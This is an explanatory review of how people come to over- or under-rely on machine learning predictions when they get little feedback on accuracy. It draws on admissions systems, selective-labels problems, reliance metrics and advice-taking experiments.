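# Over-reliance on machine learning predictions when people get little feedback on accuracy

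## Relying on a model whose accuracy cannot be checked

Machine learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, now advise people on many decisions. A loan officer sees a predicted chance of repayment, a doctor a predicted chance of recovery, and an admissions officer a predicted score for an applicant. Each can follow the prediction or overrule it. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. People who soon find out how each prediction turned out can learn when to follow the model and when to overrule it. But an admissions officer who admits a student on the model's advice waits years to find out whether the advice was good, and she never finds out about the students she turns away.

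The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin put its reviewers in roughly this position in 2013. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a model trained on 1,467 past applications to the department's PhD programme and the committee's decision on each. It gave each of the 588 new applicants a score between 0 and 5, which the reviewers could see. They had to read in full only the 148 files in the middle of the range. For the 27 at the top and the 413 at the bottom, they were instructed to "check" the score, which took about a fifth of the time of a full review, and 362 files got only this check.

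Waters and Miikkulainen report that the model was 87.1% accurate, and that rejecting every applicant would have scored 84.4%. The bigger problem is that a prediction counted as correct if it matched the committee's decision, and the committee saw the model's score while deciding. The figure does not measure how the students fared afterwards. The department used the system for seven years and then dropped it, according to Inside Higher Ed, because it had become too difficult to maintain.

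The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) reports that Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader in the autumn of 2025, and that Caltech used an AI voice interview to question roughly 10% of its early applicants about their research projects. Syracuse University uses AI for the first review of transcripts, after a trial on old applications, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. All three leave the decision to people, who must judge when to rely on the tool. Virginia Tech's head of enrolment told the Los Angeles Times that the AI is consistent and does not get tired. That is probably true, and a university can test consistency in an afternoon by scoring the same essay twice, but it takes much longer to find out whether the scores pick out the right students.

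### Why the feedback goes missing

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives two reasons people may not know how accurate a model is. Its designers may not tell them, or the outcomes may take a long time to arrive, as in admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking. A long delay also makes the feedback less useful, because conditions can change before it arrives. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill stopped scoring essay quality automatically after applicants' use of AI writing tools made the ratings less useful, according to a spokesperson cited in CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). Accurate ratings of essays from four years earlier would have been weak evidence that the system still worked.

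Waiting for outcomes does not help when the decision itself prevents them from being observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using "label" in the machine learning sense of a case's recorded outcome. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. In the formal version given in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker observes a person's features *x*, a model turns them into a score *f(x)*, and the decision-maker accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold *τ*. The outcome *y* is observed only for those accepted. Decisions about loans, school admissions, hiring and healthcare share this structure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive, especially where decisions screen people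 in or out.

As a result, admissions officers only see how applicants perform as students if they admit them, whether or not the model recommended it. When officers follow a recommendation to reject an applicant, they never learn whether it was right. A model can wrongly recommend rejecting good applicants for years without even attentive officers noticing, as long as they follow its recommendations. Studying only the admitted students does not solve this problem, because they are not a random sample of applicants.

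The people who build a model are often no more able to check its accuracy than the people who use it. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 patients who had been resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Many such patients are in a coma, and when doctors see no prospect of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have woken. This left the true outcome unknown for 1,650 patients and known for 1,026. The researchers tried ten defensible ways of filling in the unknown outcomes and trained a model on each. The ten models performed about equally well on the patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. Testing on the patients with known outcomes,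 the only ones for whom accuracy can be checked, could not have revealed this disagreement.

One common way to handle the missing outcomes is to assume that the patients whose treatment stopped would have done badly anyway. This treats the doctors' past decisions as correct, so a model is scored as accurate for repeating them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries to improve on this practice by adding experts' estimates of what would have happened. Statisticians are still working on better methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on one such attempt, attributes the difficulty to evaluation data that come from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

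In other cases people disagree about what counts as a right answer. *Artificial or intelligent?*, on machine learning in the selection of medical students, suggests that the greatest challenge may be finding an outcome to train the model against, because there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. Psychologists call this the criterion problem and have often used supervisors' ratings as a substitute. Steve Rolston, a physicist at the University of Maryland, made the same complaint about the Texas system to Inside Higher Ed. He said that if a model sorts pictures of dogs, he can check afterwards whether they are dogs, but with admissions, hiring or prison sentences "there's no obvious correct answer".

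The remaining cause is the user's own lack of expertise. When someone asks an assistant about a tax rule or a sentence in a language she cannot read, many people could check the answer right away, but she is asking because she lacks their knowledge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets more complex. If so, people rely more on AI advice when they are less able to check it.

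### How much a user may know

Research on this problem often examines three levels of feedback. With no feedback, users see only the model's predictions. With aggregate accuracy, they learn what share of a set of cases the model got right. With outcome feedback, they learn for each case whether the prediction or the decision was correct. Lu and Yin tested the first two levels in experiments. In one, 301 people completed 30 prediction tasks without learning how accurate the model was. In another, 466 people also completed 30 tasks, but learned after the first 20 that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of those 20.

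Outcome feedback is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it lets people work out when a model tends to err. An aggregate figure shows only how often it errs. Suppose that a person is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions and the model on 80. She needs to know how often the model is right when they disagree, but she cannot work this out from the two figures alone. If they disagree on only 10 questions, the model must be right on all 10 to have 10 more correct answers overall. If they disagree on 50, it is right on 30 and she is right on 20. Most users do not know their own accuracy either.

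### What counts as relying on a model

Reliance means following a model's prediction in one's own decision. Researchers distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. The two often occur together, but a reviewer with 60 files to read in one evening may follow a score he does not trust. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

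Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. None of these terms refers to how much a person uses the model overall. Someone who accepts 95% of a highly accurate model's predictions may rarely over-rely on it, while someone who accepts only a third of them may still accept the ones that are wrong.

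### The judge-advisor procedure and its measures

Researchers can tell whether a person followed advice only if they know what the person would have done without it. Psychologists solved this problem long ago for human advice with the judge-advisor study, in which a person answers a question, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of these steps. In Lu and Yin's version, the questions came from real speed-dating events. Participants read 22 facts about a dater and their date, predicted whether the dater would want to meet again, saw the model's prediction and whether it matched theirs, and then submitted a final prediction. The chance to win a $1 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct gave them a reason to try, but the check came only after the last task, so they got no feedback on accuracy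 during the tasks.

The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. The agreement fraction is easy to misread, because someone who initially agrees with the model on 20 of 30 cases and ignores it completely still scores 67%. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that cases of initial agreement cannot show whether a person relied on the advice or just kept her own opinion.

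The switch fraction avoids that problem but does not measure whether the person switched in the right places. Suppose users A and B each disagree with the model on the same 10 yes/no cases, and the model is right on 6 of them. User A switches on 5 of those 6 and on 3 of the other 4. User B switches on all 6 and on 2 of the other 4. Both switch on 8 of the 10 cases, but A ends up with 6 correct answers and B with 8.

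| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Right advice adopted | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Final answers correct | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A and B have the same switch fraction, but B gets two more answers right than A. A does no better than someone who always accepts the model's answer without reading the question.

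The middle rows of the table show the measures that separate them. Von Felten and colleagues take these from Schemmer and colleagues, who call the share of right advice adopted *relative AI reliance* and the share of wrong advice resisted *relative self-reliance*. Both count only cases where one party was right at the start and the other was wrong. A person who relied perfectly would score 100% on each. The two are reported separately because a person who always switches to the advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and a person who never switches gets the reverse.

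Published rates of over-reliance may not be comparable, because studies count it differently. When the person and the model start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, an older method records over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude the case. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method. Excluding the case is reasonable if the question is whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But measures based on disagreements miss shared mistakes, which give a person without feedback the most misleading reassurance.

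The procedure has other limits. It requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the model's. The Texas reviewers did not have to do this because the score was already on the screen, so no one could compute a switch fraction for them. Of the 22 reviewed studies, 20 used lay participants. Every measure except the agreement and switch fractions also requires the correct answers, so experimenters who study missing feedback choose tasks whose answers they have and withhold those answers from participants. The evidence therefore comes from settings where the experimenters could check accuracy, even though the participants could not.

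### Relying too often and telling cases apart badly

User A may have done poorly because he followed the model too often, or because he followed it about as often as he should but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these two causes. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the model's answer when it differs from her own, which is the switch fraction. It then compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, uses it perfectly and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

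The calculation uses four scores. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score. *R*₀ is the score from always following either the person or the model, whichever does better. *Rᵐ* is the best score anyone could reach while following the model exactly as often as the real person did, and *B* is the real person's score. The loss from relying on the model too much or too little is (*R* − *Rᵐ*)/(*R* − *R*₀). The loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is (*Rᵐ* − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

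In the example, suppose the information on each case is good enough to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The ideal decision-maker then switches only on the 6 cases where the model is right and gets all 10 cases right, which is 4 more than always following the model. Anyone who switches 8 times gets at most 8 right. A and B therefore each lose 2 of the possible 4 extra right answers by switching too often, and A also loses the other 2 through poor discrimination, while B loses no more.

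If the 10 cases instead look alike to the user, the ideal decision-maker can do no better than follow the model every time, because it is right more often than she is. Her reliance level should therefore be 100%. By this standard both users rely on the model too *little*, and B's two extra correct answers were luck. Under the ordinary definition, each wrong answer they accepted would still count as over-reliance. This difference matters a good deal where feedback is missing, because it is often unclear whether users could have spotted the errors that researchers count as over-reliance.

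Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Participants followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the model's advice on the wrong questions, and telling people to trust it less would not have helped much. The main analysis treats each question as if its right answer could be known from the information given, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, but the conclusion also held in a more cautious version of the analysis.

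### Three views of what goes wrong

People who get no feedback on a model's accuracy still have to decide how much to rely on it, and researchers disagree about how they do this and what mistakes result. The most optimistic researchers think people can use their own judgement as a check, because a model that often agrees with them, especially when they are confident (confidence-weighted agreement), is more likely to be good. Critics of this agreement heuristic reply that people's own judgement can be wrong, so a model that shares their mistakes looks more reliable than one that could correct them. Others doubt that people do much checking and attribute over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information.

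## The view that people can use their own judgement as a check

The optimistic view is that people who do better than chance at a task can tell good advisors from bad ones by how often the advisors agree with them, and that they do this without training. Psychologists developed the argument for human advisors, but the same arithmetic applies to machine learning models.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

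Take a series of yes/no questions. A person answers each one correctly with probability *p* and an advisor does so with probability *q*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the advisor is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. They give the same answer when both are right, which has probability *pq*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Their rate of agreement is therefore

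*A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

She can observe *A* without knowing a single correct answer. If she also has a fair idea of her own accuracy, she can solve for the advisor's:

*q* = (*A* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

If she is right 80% of the time and they agree on 68% of questions, *q* is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 0.8. The advisor is as accurate as she is, even though they disagree on almost a third of the questions. If she is only guessing, *p* is 0.5 and they agree half the time however good the advisor is, so she can't use their rate of agreement to estimate the advisor's accuracy.

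Few people would do this calculation, and many would treat the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that this shortcut underestimates a good advisor unless the person is always right herself. In the example, she would put the advisor's accuracy at 68% instead of 80%. But she would still rank several advisors in the right order as long as she did better than chance, because *A* rises with *q* whenever *p* is above 0.5.

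Independence also makes it possible to calculate how often a model is right when it disagrees with a person, which can't be done from their accuracy figures alone. If a person is right on 70 of 100 questions and an independent model is right on 80, they can be expected to disagree on about 38, and the model will be right on about 24 of those. When they disagree, the person should switch to the model's answer unless she has a particular reason to trust her own.

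Agreement is a weak signal of accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and wants to compare an advisor who is right 80% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. She will agree with the first on 62% of questions and with the second on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. She needs about 300 questions with each advisor for that difference to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. With outcome feedback, she would need about 40 with each.

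Similar reasoning works for questions with numerical answers. The *Introduction* to Matt Jaquiery's thesis on advice describes a standard model in which every estimate is the true value plus a random error. If two people's errors are independent and average zero, the mean squared distance between their estimates equals the sum of their mean squared errors. If someone is typically off by 12 years when dating historical events, her estimates will typically be 13 years from those of an advisor who is off by 5 years and 20 years from those of an advisor who is off by 16, so the advisor whose estimates are closer to hers is the more accurate one.

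### Why confidence should weight the evidence

Counting how often a person and a model agree gives every case equal weight, although people know some answers much better than others. An officer learns more about a model's accuracy from a high score when she is certain the applicant is weak than when she has no firm view.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose she first assumes that the advisor is right 70% of the time, and is 90% confident in her answer to a particular question. The chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If they agree, the advisor is right with probability 0.63 / 0.66, about 95%. If they disagree, either the advisor alone is right (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07) or she alone is (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). The advisor's chance of being right is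 then 0.07 / 0.34, about 21%.

| Her confidence in her answer | Chance the advisor is right if they agree | Chance the advisor is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 21% |
| 60% | 78% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |

She can use these figures to decide whether to switch to the advisor's answer when they disagree. If she is 60% confident, she should switch, because the advisor is more likely to be right. At 90% she should keep her own answer. In general, she should switch whenever the advisor's accuracy is higher than her confidence.

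She can also learn about the advisor by averaging, over many cases, the chances that the advisor was right. If the average is above 70%, her starting estimate was too low, and if it is below 70%, the estimate was too high. Cases on which she was guessing don't change the estimate.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people follow a simpler rule of this kind, which they call "agreement-in-confidence". When an advisor agrees with a person's answer, she credits the advisor with a probability of being right equal to her own confidence. When the advisor disagrees, she credits the advisor with one minus her confidence. If she is 90% confident, the advisor gets 0.9 for agreeing or 0.1 for disagreeing. If she is 60% confident, the advisor gets 0.6 or 0.4. Over time, these credits add up to an impression of how good the advisor is.

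Weighting by confidence can save a lot of time. The person who is right 70% of the time might be 90% sure on half of the questions and guessing on the other half. On the questions where she is sure, the two advisors' agreement rates would differ by 16 points instead of 8. If she ignores the rest, she can tell the advisors apart after about 140 questions with each instead of 300. This is still a lot of cases for a user who makes a few decisions a week.

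### Experiments on learning without feedback

Research on how people form opinions of their advisors goes back at least to Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). They measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. The tasks included estimating the dates of historical events. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which is called egocentric discounting. They also formed opinions of advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that people can tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback.

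On date questions, the obvious cue is how far the advice is from one's own estimate. Yaniv later found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. Researchers often describe this as a bias, but Pescetelli and Yeung argue that it may be a by-product of a sensible strategy. A person with no other evidence can reasonably treat a large gap as a sign that either she or the advisor is wrong, and use her confidence in her own estimate to judge which.

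Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea on a task that let them control accuracy. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. The boxes appeared for 160 milliseconds, and a computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants answered, rated their confidence, heard a recorded voice recommend left or right, and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from four simulated advisors, each with its own face and voice. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor sounded sure only when it was right, while the other could sound sure or unsure whether or not it was right.

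Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others heard nothing. Everyone met each advisor 100 times, and the researchers measured an advisor's influence by how much a participant's confidence rose when the advisor agreed and fell when it disagreed.

Even among the participants who heard no tone, accurate advisors had more influence than inaccurate ones, and advisors whose expressed confidence matched their accuracy had more influence than those whose confidence did not. The effects were small but statistically reliable. The advisor's accuracy accounted for about 2% of the variation in influence across the two groups. Participants' explicit ratings of the advisors' competence showed the same pattern, but without feedback the differences fell just short of significance.

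Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the two groups, but this does not show that feedback was unnecessary. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. All participants also saw their percentage of correct final answers after each block of trials. These scores could not favour any one advisor, but they gave participants a good idea of their own accuracy, which an admissions officer rarely has.

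Computer simulations gave a similar result. Without any feedback, simulated decision-makers came to trust accurate advisors more than inaccurate ones. Those who were bad at the task distinguished less between advisors, as the formula predicts, because 2*p* − 1 shrinks towards zero as a decision-maker's accuracy approaches chance. Taking advice from advisors who were much worse at the task than the decision-makers reduced accuracy, but discounting the advice according to learned trust limited the loss.

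### Whether people really weight agreement by confidence

The first experiment could not show which rule people used, because they would have favoured the accurate advisors under either simple agreement or confidence-weighted agreement. In a second experiment, again with 46 people and the dots task, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. Two advisors were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant's first answer on about 80% of trials and the other on about 60%.

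If people only count how often an advisor agrees with them, they should not notice a difference in accuracy between two advisors who agree equally often. They might notice it if they give more weight to agreement with answers they are confident in, because the more accurate advisor agrees with them more often when they are right, and people tend to be more confident when they are right.

Without feedback, agreement mattered much more than accuracy. Participants rated the agreeing advisors as more competent, and their ratings showed no sign that they noticed which advisors were accurate. Accuracy did seem to have some effect on how much an advisor influenced their decisions, which Pescetelli and Yeung count as evidence for weighting by confidence. That evidence is borderline, because the test statistic was 4.09 with a reported p-value of 0.05, and in the first experiment they treated a statistic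 of 4.03 with the same reported p-value as not significant.

Their third experiment tested this more directly. Its three advisors were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants on 58% of trials, so participants could not tell them apart by counting agreements. They differed in when they agreed. When the participant's first answer was correct, the "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. The "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and a neutral advisor agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence. The researchers compared the advisors' influence on trials where participants were moderately confident and all three advisors were equally likely to agree.

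Among the 23 participants without feedback, the bias-sharing advisor had the most influence, as the theory predicts. Its lead over the neutral advisor was significant, but its lead over the anti-bias advisor, where the theory predicts the largest difference, was not significant even on a one-sided test. The anti-bias advisor also had slightly more influence than the neutral one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The 25 participants with feedback rated the anti-bias advisor highest, perhaps because it tended to support their correct answers when they most needed it.

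The experiments make it fairly likely that people use their own confidence when they judge an advisor, but they provide much weaker evidence that people weight it as Bayes' rule requires.

### Choosing whom to ask

People often decide which source to consult as well as how much to believe it. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments on the choice of source and analysed data from 360 people. Participants answered questions with advice from one simulated advisor and then from another. They could then choose between the two on each new question.

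The experiments used two tasks. In the dots task, participants never got feedback and usually did 60 trials with each advisor in the learning phase. The history task asked whether events happened before or after a given year, such as Roger Bannister running the first four-minute mile, usually with 15 questions per advisor in the learning phase. Some participants in the history task learned the right answers during this phase and others did not. For the comparison between an accurate advisor and an agreeing one, the history task instead asked people to place each event on a timeline.

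The table shows the average share of choices that went to the first advisor named in each row, with the number of participants. "n.s." means the share did not differ significantly from 50%.

| Advisors on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or inaccurate | 57% (50 people) | 45%, n.s. (28) | 67% (34) |
| Often agreeing or seldom agreeing | 61% (50) | 63% (35) | 52%, n.s. (39) |
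| Accurate or agreeing | 54%, n.s. (64) | 49%, n.s. (29) | 83% (31) |

People preferred the accurate advisor in the dots task, without ever learning a correct answer, but not in the dates task. This may be because the two advisors agreed with participants almost equally often in the dates task. Participants were right on only 59% of the dates questions, so by the agreement formula the accurate advisor agreed with them on about 55% of questions and the inaccurate one on about 52%. With 15 questions each, chance alone would make the inaccurate advisor agree at least as often for roughly half of the participants. In the dots task, where the gap was about 8 points over 60 trials, this would happen to about one participant in five. The dates result is therefore weak evidence against the optimistic view, because there was almost no difference in agreement for people to notice. But the difference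 may often be this small for real users too.

In both tasks, people who got no feedback preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often. The two advisors in the dots task were equally accurate, so agreement was the only reason to prefer one. Feedback seemed to remove the preference in the dates task, although the difference between the groups with and without feedback was not significant.

The bottom row is harder to explain. In the dots task, participants without feedback had no preference between the advisors on average. Some always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest fell in between. The agreeing advisor agreed with participants on 80% of trials and was right on about 63%, while the accurate advisor agreed on about 63% and was right on 80%. Anyone who judged advisors by agreement alone should therefore have preferred the agreeing one. Weighting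 agreement by confidence would shrink that advisor's lead but could not reverse it, even for someone with perfectly calibrated confidence.

Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that agreement may have made people suspicious when they were very unsure of their own answer. They say it is also possible that some people value agreement while others value accuracy, or that people choose arbitrarily when they have no better basis for choosing. They found no significant correlation between how often an advisor had agreed with a person and how strongly that person preferred it, but agreement rates varied too little for this to be strong evidence. On the whole, the result is mildly encouraging for the optimists. People without feedback tended to prefer an advisor that agreed with them to one that disagreed, but they did not consistently choose an agreeable advisor over an accurate one.

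People may recognise a good advisor and still rely on it too little. In the first dots experiment, participants were right about 71% of the time on their own and the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time, so always following it would have improved their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. They improved by only about 3 points after seeing its advice. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that people discount advice. People who judge a model by their own opinions may therefore rely too little on a model that is better than they are, even if they can see that it is good.

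### What the method needs in order to work

The method only works if people answer each case themselves before they see the advice, which the Texas reviewers did not have to do. It also requires calibrated confidence. If a person is right on only 70% of the answers she gives with 90% confidence, she will blame the advisor for too many disagreements. Participants in the dots and dates tasks were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Calibration requires this, but it also requires that 90% confidence mean a 90% chance of being right, which does not follow from that result. Jaquiery and Yeung also excluded 52 people from the dots task, about a quarter of those who took it, because their confidence ratings were too bunched or lopsided for the experiment to use. It is unclear how well the method would work for such people.

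The person's errors must also be independent of the advisor's. Pescetelli and Yeung could guarantee this in their first experiment because they programmed the advisors. A real model may tend to make the same mistakes as its user, in which case their agreement will make it look more accurate than it is. Without correct answers, the user cannot easily check whether this is happening. Experiments with conversational assistants have also produced results that are hard to reconcile with the optimistic view. Still, people who know something about the task, form their own opinion first and make different mistakes from the model can use how often they agree with it as evidence of its accuracy, long before any outcomes arrive.

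## The view that agreement misleads when people are wrong themselves

Critics of the agreement heuristic accept the arithmetic behind it but doubt that people know how accurate they themselves are, or that their mistakes are independent of the model's. The Texas admissions model learned from the committee's past decisions, so a reviewer who overlooked the same things as the committee would have been reassured by how often the model agreed with them. Even a model trained without human decisions can share human errors, because a misleadingly good file may lead both the model and the reviewer to overrate an applicant.

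### Three equally accurate models

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge machine learning models by whether the models agree with them, when agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. They needed cases that people felt sure about, whether or not they were right. In a pilot study, 315 people each predicted the outcomes of 20 speed dates from a pool of 214 and rated their confidence. For the first 20 tasks of Experiment 1, Lu and Yin chose dates that were in the top quarter of the pool for average confidence and on which at least 80% of people had given the same answer. This majority answer was right on 14 dates and wrong on 6.

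Each of the 301 participants in Experiment 1 then worked with one of three models. Lu and Yin scripted the models' predictions so that every model was right on 14 of the 20 dates and predicted a second meeting equally often. The models differed in which dates they got wrong.

| Model | Agrees with the majority | Right where the majority is right | Right where the majority is wrong | Right in total |
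|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 14 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 |

The high-agreement model repeats all six of the majority's mistakes, so it can't correct any of them. The low-agreement model is right on those six dates but wrong on six others that the majority gets right. Someone who gave the majority answers and could tell when to switch would get all 20 right with the low-agreement model and only 14 with the high-agreement one.

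Suppose a participant knows she is right on 70% of these dates and assumes that the model's errors are independent of hers. The agreement formula would then estimate accuracy at 25% for the low-agreement model, 100% for the medium-agreement model and 175% for the high-agreement model, although all three are 70% accurate.

The impossible 175% is at least useful as a warning that her errors and the model's are not independent. If they were, she could not expect to agree with any model more often than she is right, because even a perfect model would disagree with her whenever she was wrong. If she agrees with a model much more often than she is right over many cases, they therefore share mistakes. But she can notice this only if she knows her own accuracy, and this check would not flag the medium-agreement model.

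Participants did not always give the majority answer, so they actually agreed with the three models on 45%, 67% and 90% of the dates. They then made 10 more predictions about dates that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. The three models gave identical predictions for these dates and were right on 7 of the 10. Any difference in reliance between the groups therefore came from their experience with the first 20 predictions.

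People who had worked with the high-agreement model relied on it more than those who had worked with the low-agreement model. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations for the agreement fraction and 0.49 for the switch fraction, which are small to moderate effects. The high-agreement group also trusted their model more and thought it was more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable.

Participants relied more on the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. This may not have left them with fewer correct answers, since the model was right on 7 of the 10 dates and they may have done worse alone. But they had no good reason to rely on one model more than another, and they would presumably have relied just as much on a model that agreed with them but was poor at the harder cases. In another of the researchers' experiments, agreement no longer had a clear effect on reliance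 once participants learned how accurate the model had been on the first 20 dates.

The experiment is good evidence that people use agreement to judge a model when they have little else to go on. It doesn't measure how often agreement misleads them in practice, because Lu and Yin chose the dates so that the majority would be confidently wrong on 30% of them. They also wrote the predictions themselves, although they point out that real models with similar accuracy on a problem can make very different predictions.

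### Overconfidence and shared mistakes

Misjudging one's own accuracy and sharing a model's mistakes cause different problems. Suppose a user believes she is right on 95% of the cases she feels sure about, but she is right on only 70%. A model that is 90% accurate, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, will agree with her on 66% of these cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If she puts 66% and the 95% she believes into the formula, she will estimate the model's accuracy as (0.66 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 68%.

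She sees every disagreement as a mistake by the model, so she concludes that it is much worse than she is and keeps her own answer whenever they disagree. In 100 cases they will disagree on about 34, and the model will be right on 27 of those. Following it would have raised her accuracy from 70% to 90%, but overconfidence has led her to under-rely on it.

If a model makes exactly the same mistakes as she does, it always agrees with her, so she thinks it is perfect, although it is only 70% accurate. On the cases she feels sure about, this does not change her answers, because the model never suggests a different one. The agreement does harm if it leads her not to check an answer she would otherwise have checked, or if she moves on to harder cases and follows the model because it seemed to do so well on the easy ones.

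| Model | True accuracy | How often it agrees with her | Accuracy she infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of her | 90% | 66% | About 68% |
| Makes the same mistakes | 70% | 100% | 100% |

She therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, by a wide margin. If she knew that her own accuracy was 70%, she would correctly infer that the independent model was 90% accurate. She would also suspect the copycat, because a model should not always agree with someone who is right only 70% of the time. But a model that shares only some of her mistakes could still mislead her.

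A small overlap in mistakes can matter a lot. Let *c* be the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds *pq*, its value if their errors were independent. Their individual accuracies are fixed, so the probability that both are wrong must also rise by *c*, and their agreement rate rises by 2*c*. Even if she knows her own accuracy, her estimate of the model's will be too high by

2*c* / (2*p* − 1).

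In Lu and Yin's experiment, the medium-agreement model and the majority were both right on 55% of the first 20 dates. The figure would have been 49% if they had been right independently of each other, so *c* is 0.06. When *p* is 0.7, that is enough to make a 70% accurate model look perfect. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the same overlap would add 15 points to the model's apparent accuracy instead of 30. People who are only moderately good at a task therefore depend more on the independence assumption than experts do, and they are probably less able to tell whether it holds.

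Underconfidence causes the opposite error. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time but thinks she is right only 65% of the time, and a model that is 70% accurate makes its errors independently of hers. They will agree on 62% of cases, so she will infer that the model is right 90% of the time and defer to it, even though it is less accurate than she is.

Lu and Yin similarly warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that would complement them. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because a user who rejects good advice and gets no feedback never learns that rejecting it was a mistake.

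### People who feel unsure

Participants in Experiment 1 began with cases that most people felt sure about. In practice, people agree and disagree with models on both easy and hard cases, so in Experiment 3 Lu and Yin varied confidence while trying to keep agreement constant. The 402 participants first made 12 predictions with a model that agreed with the majority on 8 dates and disagreed on 4. Lu and Yin independently varied whether people tended to feel sure about six of the agreements and about the four disagreements. In every version the model was right on 10 of the 12 dates. Participants then predicted the same 10 difficult dates as in Experiment 1, again without feedback.

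Lu and Yin expected people to rely on the model more if they had agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, and less if they had disagreed with it on such cases. Confidence-weighted agreement predicts both effects, but neither held in general. Confident disagreements reduced later reliance among people whose agreements with the model had come mostly on cases they felt sure about (effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.27 on the two measures of reliance), but made no significant difference among those whose agreements had come mostly on cases they felt unsure about.

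People's estimates of accuracy suggest a reason. Those who had agreed with the model on uncertain cases rated its accuracy lower, but they also rated their own accuracy lower. People relied on the model more when they rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. This is sensible up to a point, because whether people follow a model should depend on whether it is more accurate than they are.

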